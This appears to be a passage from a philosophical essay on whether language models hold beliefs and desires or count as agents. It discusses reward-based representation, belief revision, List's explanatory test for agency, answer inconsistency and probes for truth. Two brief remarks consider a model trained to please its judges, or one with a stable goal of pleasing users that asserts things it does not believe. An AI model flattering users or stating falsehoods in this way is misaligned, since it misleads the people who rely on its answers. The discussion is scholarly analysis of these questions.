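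Reward may also affect what a model's states represent. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training on prediction alone gives these states the function of tracking text. When people then reward factually accurate answers, training selects states that help get the facts right, which gives them the function of representing the world. On this view, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to represent the world. The weakness of this argument is that human judges reward answers that seem accurate to them. If a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth, training may select for pleasing the judge. A reward that depends on whether a program runs correctly is less open to this objection.

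The philosopher Grace Helton holds that someone believes a thing only if they can give it up in response to strong evidence. A language model may not meet this condition, because its weights are normally fixed once training ends. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can still change its answers in response to evidence within a conversation. The change disappears when the conversation ends, but people forget things too. This reply supports short-lived beliefs better than lasting ones, because the conversation doesn't change what the weights store.

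### Agency as the best explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test that does not consider how a system learned. He argues that free will requires intentional agency, the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. He defines a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved. Taken literally, these definitions might apply to a thermostat. List excludes such cases by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an agent. We have none for a thermostat, because its switching rule explains its behaviour just as well as beliefs and desires would.

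Unlike Dennett, he treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself. Physicists likewise believe that gravity is real, and not just a useful way of talking, because it explains so much. This answers the complaint that agency depends on the observer, but it means that a successful explanation could mislead us about whether a system is an agent.

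List also asks what controls a system's actions. A state makes the difference to an action if the system wouldn't have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it had circumstances been slightly different. In his example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" explains her raised arm better than the exact pattern of neurons does. The planned rhymes in Haiku come close to passing this test, because editing a plan usually changed how the line ended. But planning one line of verse is a small part of what agents do, and List claims only that such systems can be agents, not that any particular one is.

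Size is not part of this test. A vast range of behaviour matters only when goals explain it and nothing simpler does. List therefore has to address the objection that a language model's answers vary too much for stable beliefs to explain them.

### One question, several answers

Some inconsistency arises because a chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. If a model always gives one answer a probability of 90 per cent and a conflicting answer 10 per cent, two attempts at the question will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, of cases, even though nothing inside the model has changed.

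A harmless change of wording is more troubling when it alters the probabilities themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein call such instability "potentially the most serious threat" to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem doesn't care about chess. Or the model might have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe.

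Without independent evidence, either reply could be made on behalf of any system. We could divide even the most erratic machine into thousands of short-lived agents, each perfectly consistent. To support the first reply, researchers would have to show that an agent keeps to its aims within a conversation when they rephrase its instructions or put obstacles in its way. The second reply needs evidence of the model's beliefs other than what it says.

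Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have looked for such evidence. They propose that an internal state counts as a belief only if it is usually accurate, is consistent with the model's other such states, works the same way across subjects, and guides the model's output. List quotes their view that beliefs might well help a model predict tokens, which makes the question largely empirical. But when they tested popular probes meant to detect truth, the probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had learned from. The probes had apparently detected a property that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those in Wikipedia. The failure may lie in the method rather than the model, as it did with the first linear probes of Othello-GPT.

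A vast output space makes this problem worse. A thermostat can hardly contradict itself, because it can only switch the boiler on or off. A system that can assert 1,000 different claims has 499,500 pairs of claims to keep consistent, and it can word each claim in many ways. A larger output space therefore means a system must maintain more consistency to count as having beliefs, but doesn't help it do so.

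Inconsistent answers don't rule out belief. A patient may tell a doctor one thing about their drinking and a friend another, and we still think they have a belief about it, because what they buy and hide is consistent with a single belief. The comparable evidence for a language model would be an internal state that stays the same when the wording changes and guides several tasks, such as answering a question, writing a program and choosing a move in a game. If the state changed with every rewording, the model would have no stable belief on that subject, however well it answered any one version of the question.
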